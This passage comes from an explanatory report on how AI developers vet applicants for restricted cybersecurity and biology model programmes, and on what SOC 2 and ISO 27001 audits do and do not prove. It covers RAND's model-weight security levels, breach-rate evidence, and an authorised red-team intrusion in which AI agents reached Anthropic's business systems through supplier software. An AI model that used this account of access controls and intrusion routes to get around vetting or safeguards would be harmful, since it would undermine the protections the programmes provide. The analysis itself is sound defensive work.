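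A laboratory at a US university that has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI can apply through an academic plan, led by its principal investigator. Approval of one laboratory does not extend to others with the same university email domain. This precaution would also be sensible for certificates, since a university's certificate might cover its central computing service but not the laboratory that wants the model.

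In its GPT-Rosalind guide, OpenAI cites its own SOC 2 Type II compliance to reassure institutions about their research data, but it does not ask them to show the same compliance.

### Google, Amazon and models anyone can download

According to Shao, Google's own programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon, one of the company's most advanced models, without its usual cybersecurity guardrails. Shao does not describe the vetting, so it may rely on certificates, declarations, personal contacts or all of these.

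Amazon is a distributor for Daybreak. Customers contact their Amazon account team, but OpenAI decides whether to grant access, so an applicant it has refused cannot buy the same access through Amazon. OpenAI does not currently offer GPT-Rosalind through Amazon Bedrock.

Access programmes suit models that stay on a company's servers. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights (the numbers a computer needs to run a model) of many of its models, and Meta did the same with its Llama family. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw access or insist on a hardware key. It could ask for a certificate before the download, but an approved customer could then pass the file to anyone.

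### Do governments make buyers prove their security?

Governments have asked for security credentials for years, but mostly from sellers. An AI company that wants to sell a cloud service to a US federal agency, for example, may need an authorisation from FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing such services. The authorisation covers the seller's ability to protect the agency's data, but not whether the agency will use the model responsibly. The European Union's AI Act also puts the duty on sellers, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on.

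In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that set security conditions for buyers, mainly of chips. The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have restricted exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world. A data-centre operator could avoid seeking a licence for each shipment if the department approved it in advance as a "validated end user". To qualify, the operator had to meet security standards that drew on FedRAMP High, the programme's most demanding level. The department thus took a standard written for sellers and applied it to buyers, much as Anthropic does when it accepts a SOC 2 report from a red team's employer.

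The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. But its data-centre conditions applied to whoever ran the building and the machines, so a bank that only sent requests to a model there would not have had to meet them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It is a precedent for a government that wants to set security conditions on access to AI, but its conditions were never tested in practice.

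In 2026 the US government has intervened more directly by suspending Mythos 5 and taking part in Anthropic's reviews for Specialized Access. Officials who judge organisations one by one can ask for an audit report even if no published rule requires one.

OpenAI's August terms for Daybreak allow government customers access only for authorised defensive work in support of an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure. Contractors can use it only for that work, not for their own corporate security or commercial products. OpenAI names no security credential in these terms either. A defence contractor may well hold one, but the obligation comes from its government contracts and the information it handles rather than from using the model.

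### The programmes compared

The table sorts the programmes by the main proof of security that each publicly asks for. It leaves out Fairwind because "vetted" could describe any of the four categories.

| Proof of security | Programme and applicant | Other main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate required | None of the programmes listed here | |
| Certificate accepted | Anthropic CVP, Red Team: a company's own staff | Declared controls; evidence of the team's skill |
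| Self-declaration | Anthropic CVP, Defense | Identity; description of the work |
| Self-declaration | Anthropic CVP, Red Team: testing firms and government teams | Professional standing for firms; evidence of skill for government teams |
| Self-declaration | Anthropic CVP, Specialized | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government |
| Self-declaration | Daybreak Blue and Red: organisations | Business verification; suitability review; single sign-on for Red; extra approval and a network allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber |
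| Self-declaration | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Identity and affiliation; research purpose |
| Self-declaration | GPT-Rosalind: institutions | Government ID; business information; research purpose |
| Identity check only | No exact match; Daybreak Blue for individuals is closest | Paid plan; hardware key that OpenAI verifies |

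## What does a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate show, and what does it leave out?

A company that applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access can attach a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as proof of its security programme. A sound report with a clean opinion shows that an accounting firm tested a list of controls in a particular system over a particular period and concluded that they met the AICPA's criteria. A sound certificate shows that a certification body examined how the company manages security within a stated scope and found that it met the standard.

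A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate is much better evidence than a ticked box on an application form, because an outsider with a professional reputation at stake has looked at the company's records. The company has had to put someone in charge of security, write down its rules and keep evidence that staff follow them. A company in which nobody knows who holds which login would struggle to get through the audit.

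A SOC 2 Type II report sets out every control and test, whereas an ISO 27001 certificate is usually a page or two long and gives little beyond the company's name, the scope and the dates. A reader also needs the statement of applicability to learn which controls the company uses. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists one, but Anthropic's published rules do not ask Red Team applicants to provide one.

### A close look at METR's report

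Companies rarely publish their SOC 2 reports, so METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a useful example of what one contains. The audited platform includes the machines that run the tests, the stored results, the web page where staff view them, and Middleman, a service that passes requests to the models. The audit excludes developers' sandboxes, so an AI company that gave METR early access to a model would need to ask whether engineers could also reach that model from a sandbox.

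The security category has 33 criteria, and METR's managers list the controls that they believe satisfy each one. Some controls count towards several criteria. The annual risk assessment, for example, counts towards six, including one on fraud and one on business disruption. METR lists no control for the criterion on physical access, because AWS runs the buildings. Its other controls include quarterly reviews of staff access and three-day deadlines for removing a departing employee's access and installing critical security patches.

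A control's exact wording can matter. METR requires sign-in to its audited systems to include "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". MFA is multi-factor sign-in, and an SSH key is a file that identifies a user to a server. Because of the "and/or", a system that asked only for a username and password would arguably comply. METR has other barriers, such as a private network that staff must join before they can open the platform's web pages. But an AI company that wanted phishing-resistant sign-in could not conclude from this control that METR uses it.

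METR's description includes two measures that an AI company might look for but that do not appear in the list matching controls to criteria. METR commits to penetration tests of its production environment, but no control in the list is a penetration test. METR also says it has protected its partners' secrets, which can include the existence of an unreleased model, through methods such as code names and information silos within teams. Neither of these methods is in the list. METR may well do all of this, but a reader who wants assurance about it has to ask METR.

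The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that, "in all material respects", METR had described its platform properly and designed its controls suitably. Because the report is Type I, the auditor did not test whether people who left had lost access within three days. None of this suggests that METR's security is poor. A larger company's report would probably raise similar questions, but few outsiders would get to read it.

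### Where the assurance runs out

The organisation decides what the auditor looks at. The AICPA allows its criteria to apply to a whole business, one division, one function or one type of information. A bank might commission an audit of its online payment service because its business customers ask for one. Its red team may work in a separate laboratory, with its own laptops and network, because its attack tools would set off alarms on the bank's main network. The bank could then present a clean report that covers none of the computers on which the red team would use Claude.

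Management also chooses the controls and, to a large extent, how demanding they are. A company that promises to close departing employees' accounts within 30 days, and always does, would have no exceptions. One that promises to do it within a day but twice takes three would have two, even though its former employees keep their access for far less time. An auditor could object that 30 days is too long for the risks involved, but the criteria set no fixed limit to cite.

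Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose that 400 people left a company during the year, that the company forgot to close the accounts of four of them, and that the auditor checks 25 leavers at random. The chance of missing all four is (375/400) × (374/399) × (373/398) × (372/397), or about 77%. If the company had forgotten 40 leavers, the chance of missing them all would fall to about 7%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a control that fails regularly, but it can easily miss a rare failure, even though a single open account is enough for a thief.

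The evidence in a report can also be out of date. Insight Assurance signed METR's report on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date on which it judged the controls. METR notes that after that date it replaced its main internal service, an older tool called Vivaria, with Inspect Action. Type II reports also become outdated. If a company's audit period ended in March and it set up its red team in June, no auditor has tested how that team handles its accounts. Companies can avoid gaps between reports. OpenAI has one for January to June 2025 and another for July 2025 to June 2026, but a customer who reads the second in December 2026 has no audit evidence about the past five months.

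Most companies also depend on suppliers that their auditor does not examine. METR's auditor assumed that AWS guards its data centres and properly destroys old equipment, and METR reads AWS's own SOC 2 report each year. But METR also uses Auth0 to manage identities, GitHub for source code and Bitwarden for passwords. An attacker who broke into one of those services might not need physical access to AWS's data centres. METR's listed controls for such suppliers are written agreements and a yearly review of critical suppliers.

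Even within these boundaries, an auditor offers only "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. Insight Assurance warns that people make mistakes and bypass controls, and that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. For example, a company may require one employee to request access and another to approve it. An auditor can confirm from the records that every request had an approver, but the records would look the same if the two employees had agreed to let a friend in.

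### Would an audit cover the controls Anthropic asks for?

Red Team applicants declare that they have six controls, and an audit could replace that declaration only if it covered the same controls. In the table, "required" means the standard requires the control itself. "Usually present" means the standard requires a broader result that most organisations would probably achieve partly through the control. "Absent" means an organisation could pass without the control. The numbers refer to controls in Annex A of the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001.

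| Control | SOC 2 security criteria | ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Absent: access must be secure, by any suitable method | Absent: authentication must be secure, by any suitable method (8.5) |
| API keys replaced every seven days | Absent: credentials need control, but on no fixed schedule | Absent: the same (5.17) |
| Company-domain accounts | Usually present: the organisation must register and authorise users | Usually present: the organisation must manage identities from creation to removal (5.16) |
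| Organisation-controlled devices | Usually present: the organisation must keep out malicious software and protect information in transit | Usually present: the organisation must protect information on staff devices, which may be personal ones (8.1) |
| Outbound network controls | Absent: the organisation must restrict who sends information out, but not where computers may connect | Usually present in part: the organisation must manage access to outside websites (8.23) |
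| Background checks | Usually present: the organisation must show a commitment to integrity and competence | Required, unless the organisation justifies leaving them out (6.1) |

Only one of the twelve entries is "required". Neither standard includes phishing-resistant sign-in or short-lived keys, the two controls that do most to protect Claude from a stolen login.

Many audited companies use some form of multi-factor sign-in. The AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022, and Drata, which sells compliance software, gives multi-factor sign-in as an example of what they now suggest. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says the revision also encourages companies to consider the accounts that programs use and the recovery of laptops. However, points of focus are optional, as the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stresses. A company could also follow the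 suggestion on multi-factor sign-in by using codes sent by text message, which are not phishing-resistant.

METR's controls illustrate the entry on outbound connections. METR has firewalls, intrusion detection and encrypted transmission, but lists no control that limits which outside addresses its computers may contact. Its background checks apply to "new employees", so someone who joined before the rule might never have had one. The ISO text is stricter, calling for checks before people join and continually afterwards, in proportion to the risk.

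Even the favourable entries may not hold if the audit's scope leaves out the people who use Claude or their computers. A company might pass its audit by requiring managed laptops for everyone who handles customer data, while its red team signs in to Claude from personal machines. The declaration that Anthropic requires is weaker evidence than an audit, but it covers the people who use Claude and the computers they use. A SOC 2 report could provide stronger evidence about those same people and computers if the company put its Claude workspace in scope and listed seven-day key replacement as one of its controls, because the auditor would then have to test that control.

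### Lawful use and real identity

Suppose a company hacks its clients' competitors for money. It protects its client list, closes departing employees' accounts on time, trains its staff and makes them sign a code of conduct. It could do well against the SOC 2 security criteria because they concern the protection of its own information and systems. An honest auditor who happened to discover the hacking would probably withdraw, but the criteria do not require auditors to look for it.

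The AICPA notes that accountants generally don't use the SOC 2 criteria to report on whether an organisation complies with laws or contracts; that is a separate kind of engagement. ISO/IEC 27001 goes slightly further, because Annex A includes a control (5.31) for identifying the legal and contractual duties that bear on information security. An auditor who checks it will look for a record of those duties, such as those under data protection law, and for signs that someone keeps the record up to date. Neither kind of auditor has any reason to read an employee's requests to Claude and decide whether the target of a requested action had agreed to it.

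A security credential is also weak evidence that a customer is who it claims to be. An auditor deals with managers and sees staff records, which would make an audit difficult for a company that existed only on paper. But neither standard requires the auditor to trace the company's ultimate owners, so a well-run front company could still pass.

An easier option for an impostor is to submit a genuine report that belongs to someone else. Anthropic tells applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the organisation it is verifying, which should stop the crudest attempts. A matching name doesn't prove that the person filling in the form works there, so Anthropic also asks about that person.

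### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold themselves

AI companies' own credentials show that an organisation can certify a great deal and still leave an important question open. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type II report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, which are four of the five SOC 2 categories. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also lists an ISO 27001 certificate, related certificates for cloud services and privacy, and compliance with the payment card industry's security standard for part of ChatGPT. The badges on the page do not all represent the same degree of scrutiny. One, for Level 1 of a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is labelled "Self-Assessment".

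OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which audits cover each product. Six of eight enterprise products fall under all three audit programmes listed: SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, each fall under only two. Customers can quickly check whether an audit covers the product they use, and few companies publish their scope this clearly.

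Anthropic's SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificate likewise concern its commercial products. According to Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, which describes Claude's approval under a Texas state programme, all processing for the Claude API takes place in a production environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II audit assessed. Both companies also follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage the development and use of AI.

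A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate gives a hospital good evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic will look after its data. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model weights are secure, and a thief could use stolen weights outside any access programme.

### Could the weights survive a determined state attacker?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), offers a scale for judging what a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate shows. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a system could withstand, and proposes a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures such a system would need.

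| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor sign-in; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
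| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | FedRAMP High; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

RAND's benchmark tables list several outside standards, but not SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The controls that auditors usually see under those two standards, such as access reviews, staff training and timely software updates, mostly resemble those in RAND's first two security levels. Even the second level, SL2, includes hardware keys for sensitive access to the weights, which neither standard requires. OpenAI has other approvals that are closer to RAND's list, such as FedRAMP Low and Moderate for its government products, but the benchmark for SL4, one of the upper levels,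 includes FedRAMP High.

Few companies promise their customers that they can withstand a foreign intelligence service, so a SOC 2 auditor has little reason to assume that one will attack. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, extortion, wiretaps and armed break-ins. It judges eight of them infeasible for ordinary criminals but feasible for states, so a company with sensible defenses against every criminal group could still have no protection against those eight.

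An audit's scope can also leave out systems that hold the model's weights. RAND considers five environments in which a company must protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations at other organisations. OpenAI's scope list covers the products that customers buy and does not mention its training or research systems. RAND points out that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere. An auditor could therefore correctly give the API a clean opinion while a copy in a research environment was exposed.

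There is some evidence that companies have held these credentials while well short of RAND's upper levels. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no AI company met SL3. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for that year covers the six months to the end of June. The SL3 claim is one paper's judgement, and companies may have improved since, but it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's audit, because the auditor applied a different test.

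AI companies do not rely on certificates when they set their own targets for protecting model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which uses RAND's security scale. The framework sets level 2 for a model that could help someone build certain weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for one that could automate AI research, provided the whole field adopts that level too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's own standard, which aims to prevent theft of weights.

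Anthropic's policy left some highly sophisticated attackers outside that standard. A critical post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company fell short even so. Part of the argument depends on who counts as an insider. The post includes Anthropic's own staff but not employees of Amazon or Google, who may have access to the systems that run Claude. METR's auditor avoided the same difficulty by leaving AWS out of the examination. The security of the weights depends on the cloud provider's staff and buildings, whichever company holds the certificate.

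RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and later work suggests it is still years away. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and concentrate on measures that companies must plan years ahead. The weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on how fast data can leave an enclave would prevent theft even if other defences failed. Commercial AI chips do not yet have some of the necessary protections.

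RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models at this level, with links that physically allow data to travel only one way. A company can earn a clean SOC 2 report without such facilities or links.

A certification scheme designed for AI security could require more than SOC 2 does but might still not protect against states. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, then compared four approaches for AI developers. It rated the security that an industry-led certificate with periodic outside audits would achieve as "medium-low", partly because whoever writes the certificate's standards might weaken them to encourage companies to join. Only government-enforced standards, with inspections and the government's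 own penetration tests, were rated "high" and had the stated aim of defending against states.

Most customers of a restricted model never hold its weights, so an AI company does not need to require SL4 or SL5 from a bank's red team. But a state that could not reach the weights might attack the bank instead. With a stolen login, it could use the model only until someone noticed, and it would leave a record of its requests. Still, a few days of use might be enough for some purposes, such as finding a way into a particular power company.

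## Are certified organisations breached less often?

Certified organisations are probably breached less often, but much of the difference may come from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate. The most favourable figures are for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme whose certificate holders make far fewer cyber insurance claims than other organisations. It is hard to find good studies that compare breaches at organisations with and without a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and much of the evidence people cite does not make that comparison.

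### What a fair comparison needs

Ideally, a researcher would take 2,000 similar companies, pay a random half of them to become certified, and count the break-ins in each half over the next few years. Without such an experiment, researchers have to compare companies that chose certification with companies that did not, and these groups already differed beforehand. For example, a company that already installs security updates promptly will find an audit cheaper, so it is more likely to pay for one, but it would also suffer fewer break-ins without the certificate.

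Company size, by contrast, can make certified companies look less secure. Large companies have more staff to deceive and more systems to attack, and they are also more likely to hold a certificate because their customers ask for one. A study therefore has to compare companies of similar size in the same industry. It also needs a stricter measure than "incident", because incidents are so common that they do little to distinguish good security from bad. GRC Solutions' *How Cyber Essentials helps organisations avoid a £195,000 risk* quotes a survey in which 82% of medium and large British businesses had a cyber incident within a year.

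A breach can also push a company to get certified, so the order of events matters. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on US breach disclosure laws, mentions research by Kwon and Johnson on how breaches affect compliance in healthcare. A researcher who simply counted past breaches at certified companies would treat some of the breaches that led to certification as failures of certification.

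Finally, a breach is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) used 213 reported breaches at 184 companies listed in New York, and cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the reported number. Audited companies keep better logs, so they may notice more breaches. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 certified companies and 120 of 1,000 uncertified ones suffer a break-in. If the certified companies report one in three and the others one in ten, the public record will include 20 breaches at certified companies and 12 at uncertified ones, even though the certified companies were breached half as often.

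### Evidence on ISO 27001 and SOC 2

*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines how share prices responded to 111 public announcements by companies that had obtained an ISO 27001 certificate. On average, the companies' shares did better than market movements would predict, by a statistically significant margin, and the size of the gain varied with industry, company size and date of certification. Investors evidently valued the certificate, but they may have expected it to win contracts rather than stop hackers. Their reaction to an announcement also cannot show whether the company was later breached.

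Other writers have looked for an answer in lists of well-known breaches. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*, a white paper from a certification business, urges companies to get certified to reduce or eliminate data breaches. It reports that only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014. If 2% of the companies large enough to appear on such a list were certified, and the certificate gave no protection, a list of 20 breaches would still contain no certified company about 67% of the time.

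*Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) argues that standards like ISO 27001 are too broad to be effective for cyber security, and cites the number of publicised breaches as evidence. That number doesn't support the claim unless we also know how many of the victims were certified and how many certified organisations had no breach. The paper also reports that 51 of 63 security requirements in a toolkit for the British health service came from the ISO 27000 family of standards. Many uncertified organisations therefore follow much of the same advice, so a study could find little difference between them and certified organisations even if the advice works well.

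Research on security more generally gives mixed results. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, one study found that universities with centralised control of IT had fewer breaches. Another found that spending on IT security reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. The likely explanation for the increase is that highly digitalised organisations spend more because they face more attacks, or that their new tools detect break-ins they would once have missed.

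SOC 2 is even harder to study than ISO 27001. For ISO 27001, a researcher could match the accredited certificates in the CertSearch register against public breach notices, but this would not show whether a breach occurred within the certificate's scope. SOC 2 has no such register, so the researcher would have to rely on companies' websites, which seldom mention a qualified opinion.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

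Cyber Essentials is much narrower than SOC 2 or ISO 27001. It covers five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor checks its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Organisations renew either certificate every year.

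In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government had long believed the scheme worked and that "we can now prove that it does". She cited insurance data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim than those without it. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) traces an earlier figure of 80% to the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 annual review, which compared certified and uncertified organisations that held the same insurance policy.

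These are very large effects. If 50 of every 1,000 uncertified organisations made a claim in a year, a 92% reduction would mean 4 in every 1,000 certified ones did. Both groups had the same policy, which removes one source of error, since one insurer might pay a claim that another's terms exclude. But Clark did not say how many policies or claims the 92% came from, or whether anyone had adjusted it for the organisations' size and industry.

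Self-selection could explain much of the gap. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If every certified organisation is careful but only a fifth of the others are, the claim rates will be 1% and 4.2%. Certified organisations would then be 76% less likely to claim, even though certification had no effect. For self-selection alone to produce a gap of 92%, the average uncertified organisation would have to be 12.5 times as likely to claim as a careful one. That is a large difference to attribute to carefulness alone, so the controls probably explain some of the gap. But certificate holders are an unusual group. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations were certified in February 2024, fewer than 1%.

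The insurance may distort the figures. CyberSmart points out that many certification providers include a policy with the certificate, often for free. A small firm that never chose its policy may be more likely to forget it has one than a firm that bought cover because it felt exposed.

The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. Holders were also more worried about a successful attack than uncertified organisations were (5.8 out of 10 against 3.7). These answers are good evidence that participants think harder about security, but their confidence in the controls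 may be misplaced. Most holders thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting warns that such organisations may be more inclined to be secure in the first place, or overconfident.

The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit from the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. This is more direct evidence for the controls than any opinion survey, but most uncertified companies have at least a firewall and some software updates.

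An AI company choosing customers may not care whether the certificate caused the low claim rate, because it only needs to know which organisations are less likely to lose control of their accounts. If careful organisations tend to hold certificates, the certificate is useful to the company even if they learned nothing from the audit. It would become less useful if careless organisations began to buy certificates just to get access. A government that promotes certificates to make the country safer, by contrast, needs them to change how organisations behave.

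Insurance claims are also an imperfect guide to the danger that concerns an AI company. If a thief steals an approved customer's login and quietly uses Claude to attack a hospital elsewhere, the customer may lose no money and so have nothing to claim for. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks that use widely available tools, but someone determined enough to target a particular red team for access to a restricted model may use more advanced methods.

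### The certificate or the control?

The Cyber Essentials figures cover the five kinds of control as a package, so they don't show which control prevented the most claims. Insurers are well placed to find out, because they can ask each applicant whether it uses a particular control, such as multi-factor sign-in, and later check which policyholders made a claim. Self-selection would remain a problem, because companies with multi-factor sign-in tend to have good backups too. Insurers could reduce it by comparing companies that differ in only one control.

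An AI company needs less statistical evidence for some controls, because how they work is well understood. A hardware key, for example, will not sign in to a fake website, no matter who owns it or how careless the rest of the company is. A SOC 2 report does not guarantee that the company uses one. The Cyber Essentials results are also better evidence for requesting specific controls than for requesting SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The scheme specifies which areas every participant must secure, and its basic level begins with a self-assessment, much as Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes do. The main difference is that under Cyber Essentials an outsider then checks the answers.

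### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security company Cathedral broke into some of the internal systems of Anthropic, which holds an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The company was working under Anthropic's programme that lets outside researchers test its systems if they report what they find.

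Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's systems through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT work. Cathedral says the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that Cathedral's report was still a draft and that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws.

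Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. Its fullest account in the press is in a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said that Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to the suppliers' tools. The systems Cathedral reached held some business contact details of customers and partners, and basic user account records. They did not hold customers' conversations with Claude, and Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the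 flaws. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a repair.

The 12 hours and the several days can both be true if Cathedral counted only the run that succeeded. The companies disagree more seriously about Cathedral's conduct and the importance of its result. Cathedral called the result a wake-up call because weaknesses in ordinary office software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced companies in the country. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

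Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the findings were significant. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view deserves some weight because he had read the draft and was speaking for neither side.

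**Was the entry point covered by an audit?** Anthropic's public list of credentials does not give the scope of the audits. Its SOC 2 Type II audit covered the production environment behind the Claude API, which is separate from the tools its sales and personnel teams use, so those tools may well have been outside that audit. The ISO 27001 certificate could cover more, because companies often include their personnel and IT departments in the management system.

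Even if the tools were in scope, an auditor would have asked whether Anthropic has agreements with its suppliers and reviews the critical ones, as METR does, but would not normally have attacked the tools. A company can do both properly and still miss a flaw in a supplier's code, and it might not class a sales tool as critical. The audits may also have covered the parts of Anthropic's response that worked, such as monitoring and the ability to cut off access quickly.

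One intrusion does not show that Anthropic's credentials were worthless. Suppose that 20% of companies like Anthropic would suffer such an intrusion in a given year if certification did nothing, and 10% if it halved the risk. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely should, after one intrusion at a certified company, put the chance that certification does nothing at 67%. But newspapers do not report on certified companies that get through the year without an intrusion, and each of those is evidence that certification halves the risk. Six of them would bring the estimate back to about 50%.

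Anthropic had also invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. A company that forbids such tests might have the same flaws, but it would have no equivalent of the Cathedral report to explain.

The intrusion is more useful as a warning about where an approved customer's access might leak. Engineers sometimes paste API keys into chat messages. If an attacker reached a bank's chat service through a supplier's tool, as Cathedral reached Anthropic's, the attacker might find and copy a key for the bank's restricted model. The bank's SOC 2 report might not cover that service, but Anthropic's seven-day rule for keys would still apply.

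## How can a certificate requirement turn into a box to tick?

Careful organisations are more likely than others to hold a security certificate, but requiring one gives less careful organisations a reason to get it too. A company that has never cared much about security but wants access to a restricted model will look for the cheapest document that satisfies the application.

### Who wants a strict audit?

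The company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. If one firm offers a SOC 2 report in three weeks for $5,000 and another wants four months and $40,000, a company that only needs a report to upload will choose the first. If the second firm wins the work and finds many problems, it may lose the client the following year.

The reader of an audit report would prefer a stricter auditor but has no say in which one the company hires, and often checks only that a report exists. A company that buys a weak audit may get what it wanted, because someone else bears the risk. Weak auditors may therefore keep their customers, while sellers of bad products in most markets eventually lose theirs. With a restricted model, the risk could fall on a hospital that has never heard of the company or its auditor.

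Software vendors have added to the pressure. Dozens of them now sell tools that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 audit. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy reported that some vendors promised results in weeks or even hours and referred customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. The tools can improve an audit, for example by pulling records straight from a client's systems so nobody has to collect screenshots. But an accounting firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor has to keep both the vendor and the client happy.

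The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. A vendor may set the deadline, sell the audit as part of a package and set the fee, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Some contracts forbid the auditor from disparaging the vendor, which could stop an auditor from telling a client that the evidence from the vendor's tool is poor.

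Terry O'Brien, a director at the auditing firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo. In August 2026, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* compared the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud. Schellman and RISCPoint have a commercial reason to complain about cheap rivals. The vendors argue, also plausibly, that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

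AI companies have probably added little to the demand for cheap audits so far, because most companies seek a SOC 2 report to satisfy ordinary business customers. A cheap audit is most tempting to a private software company that has no other proof of a security programme. But even a small access programme that accepts SOC 2 reports relies on an audit market that other buyers' habits have shaped.

### The Delve allegations

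Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar credentials. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026), the startup claimed over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries and had raised money at a $300 million valuation. In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused the startup of selling fake compliance. The writer claims to work for a company that had used Delve and to have investigated with people from other clients.

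In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Delve accepts that this happened, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that human error had exposed the spreadsheet. DeepDelver later published 575 files said to come from the leak, 494 of them SOC 2 reports, and searched them for typical sentences. One sentence, about software that scans devices, appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

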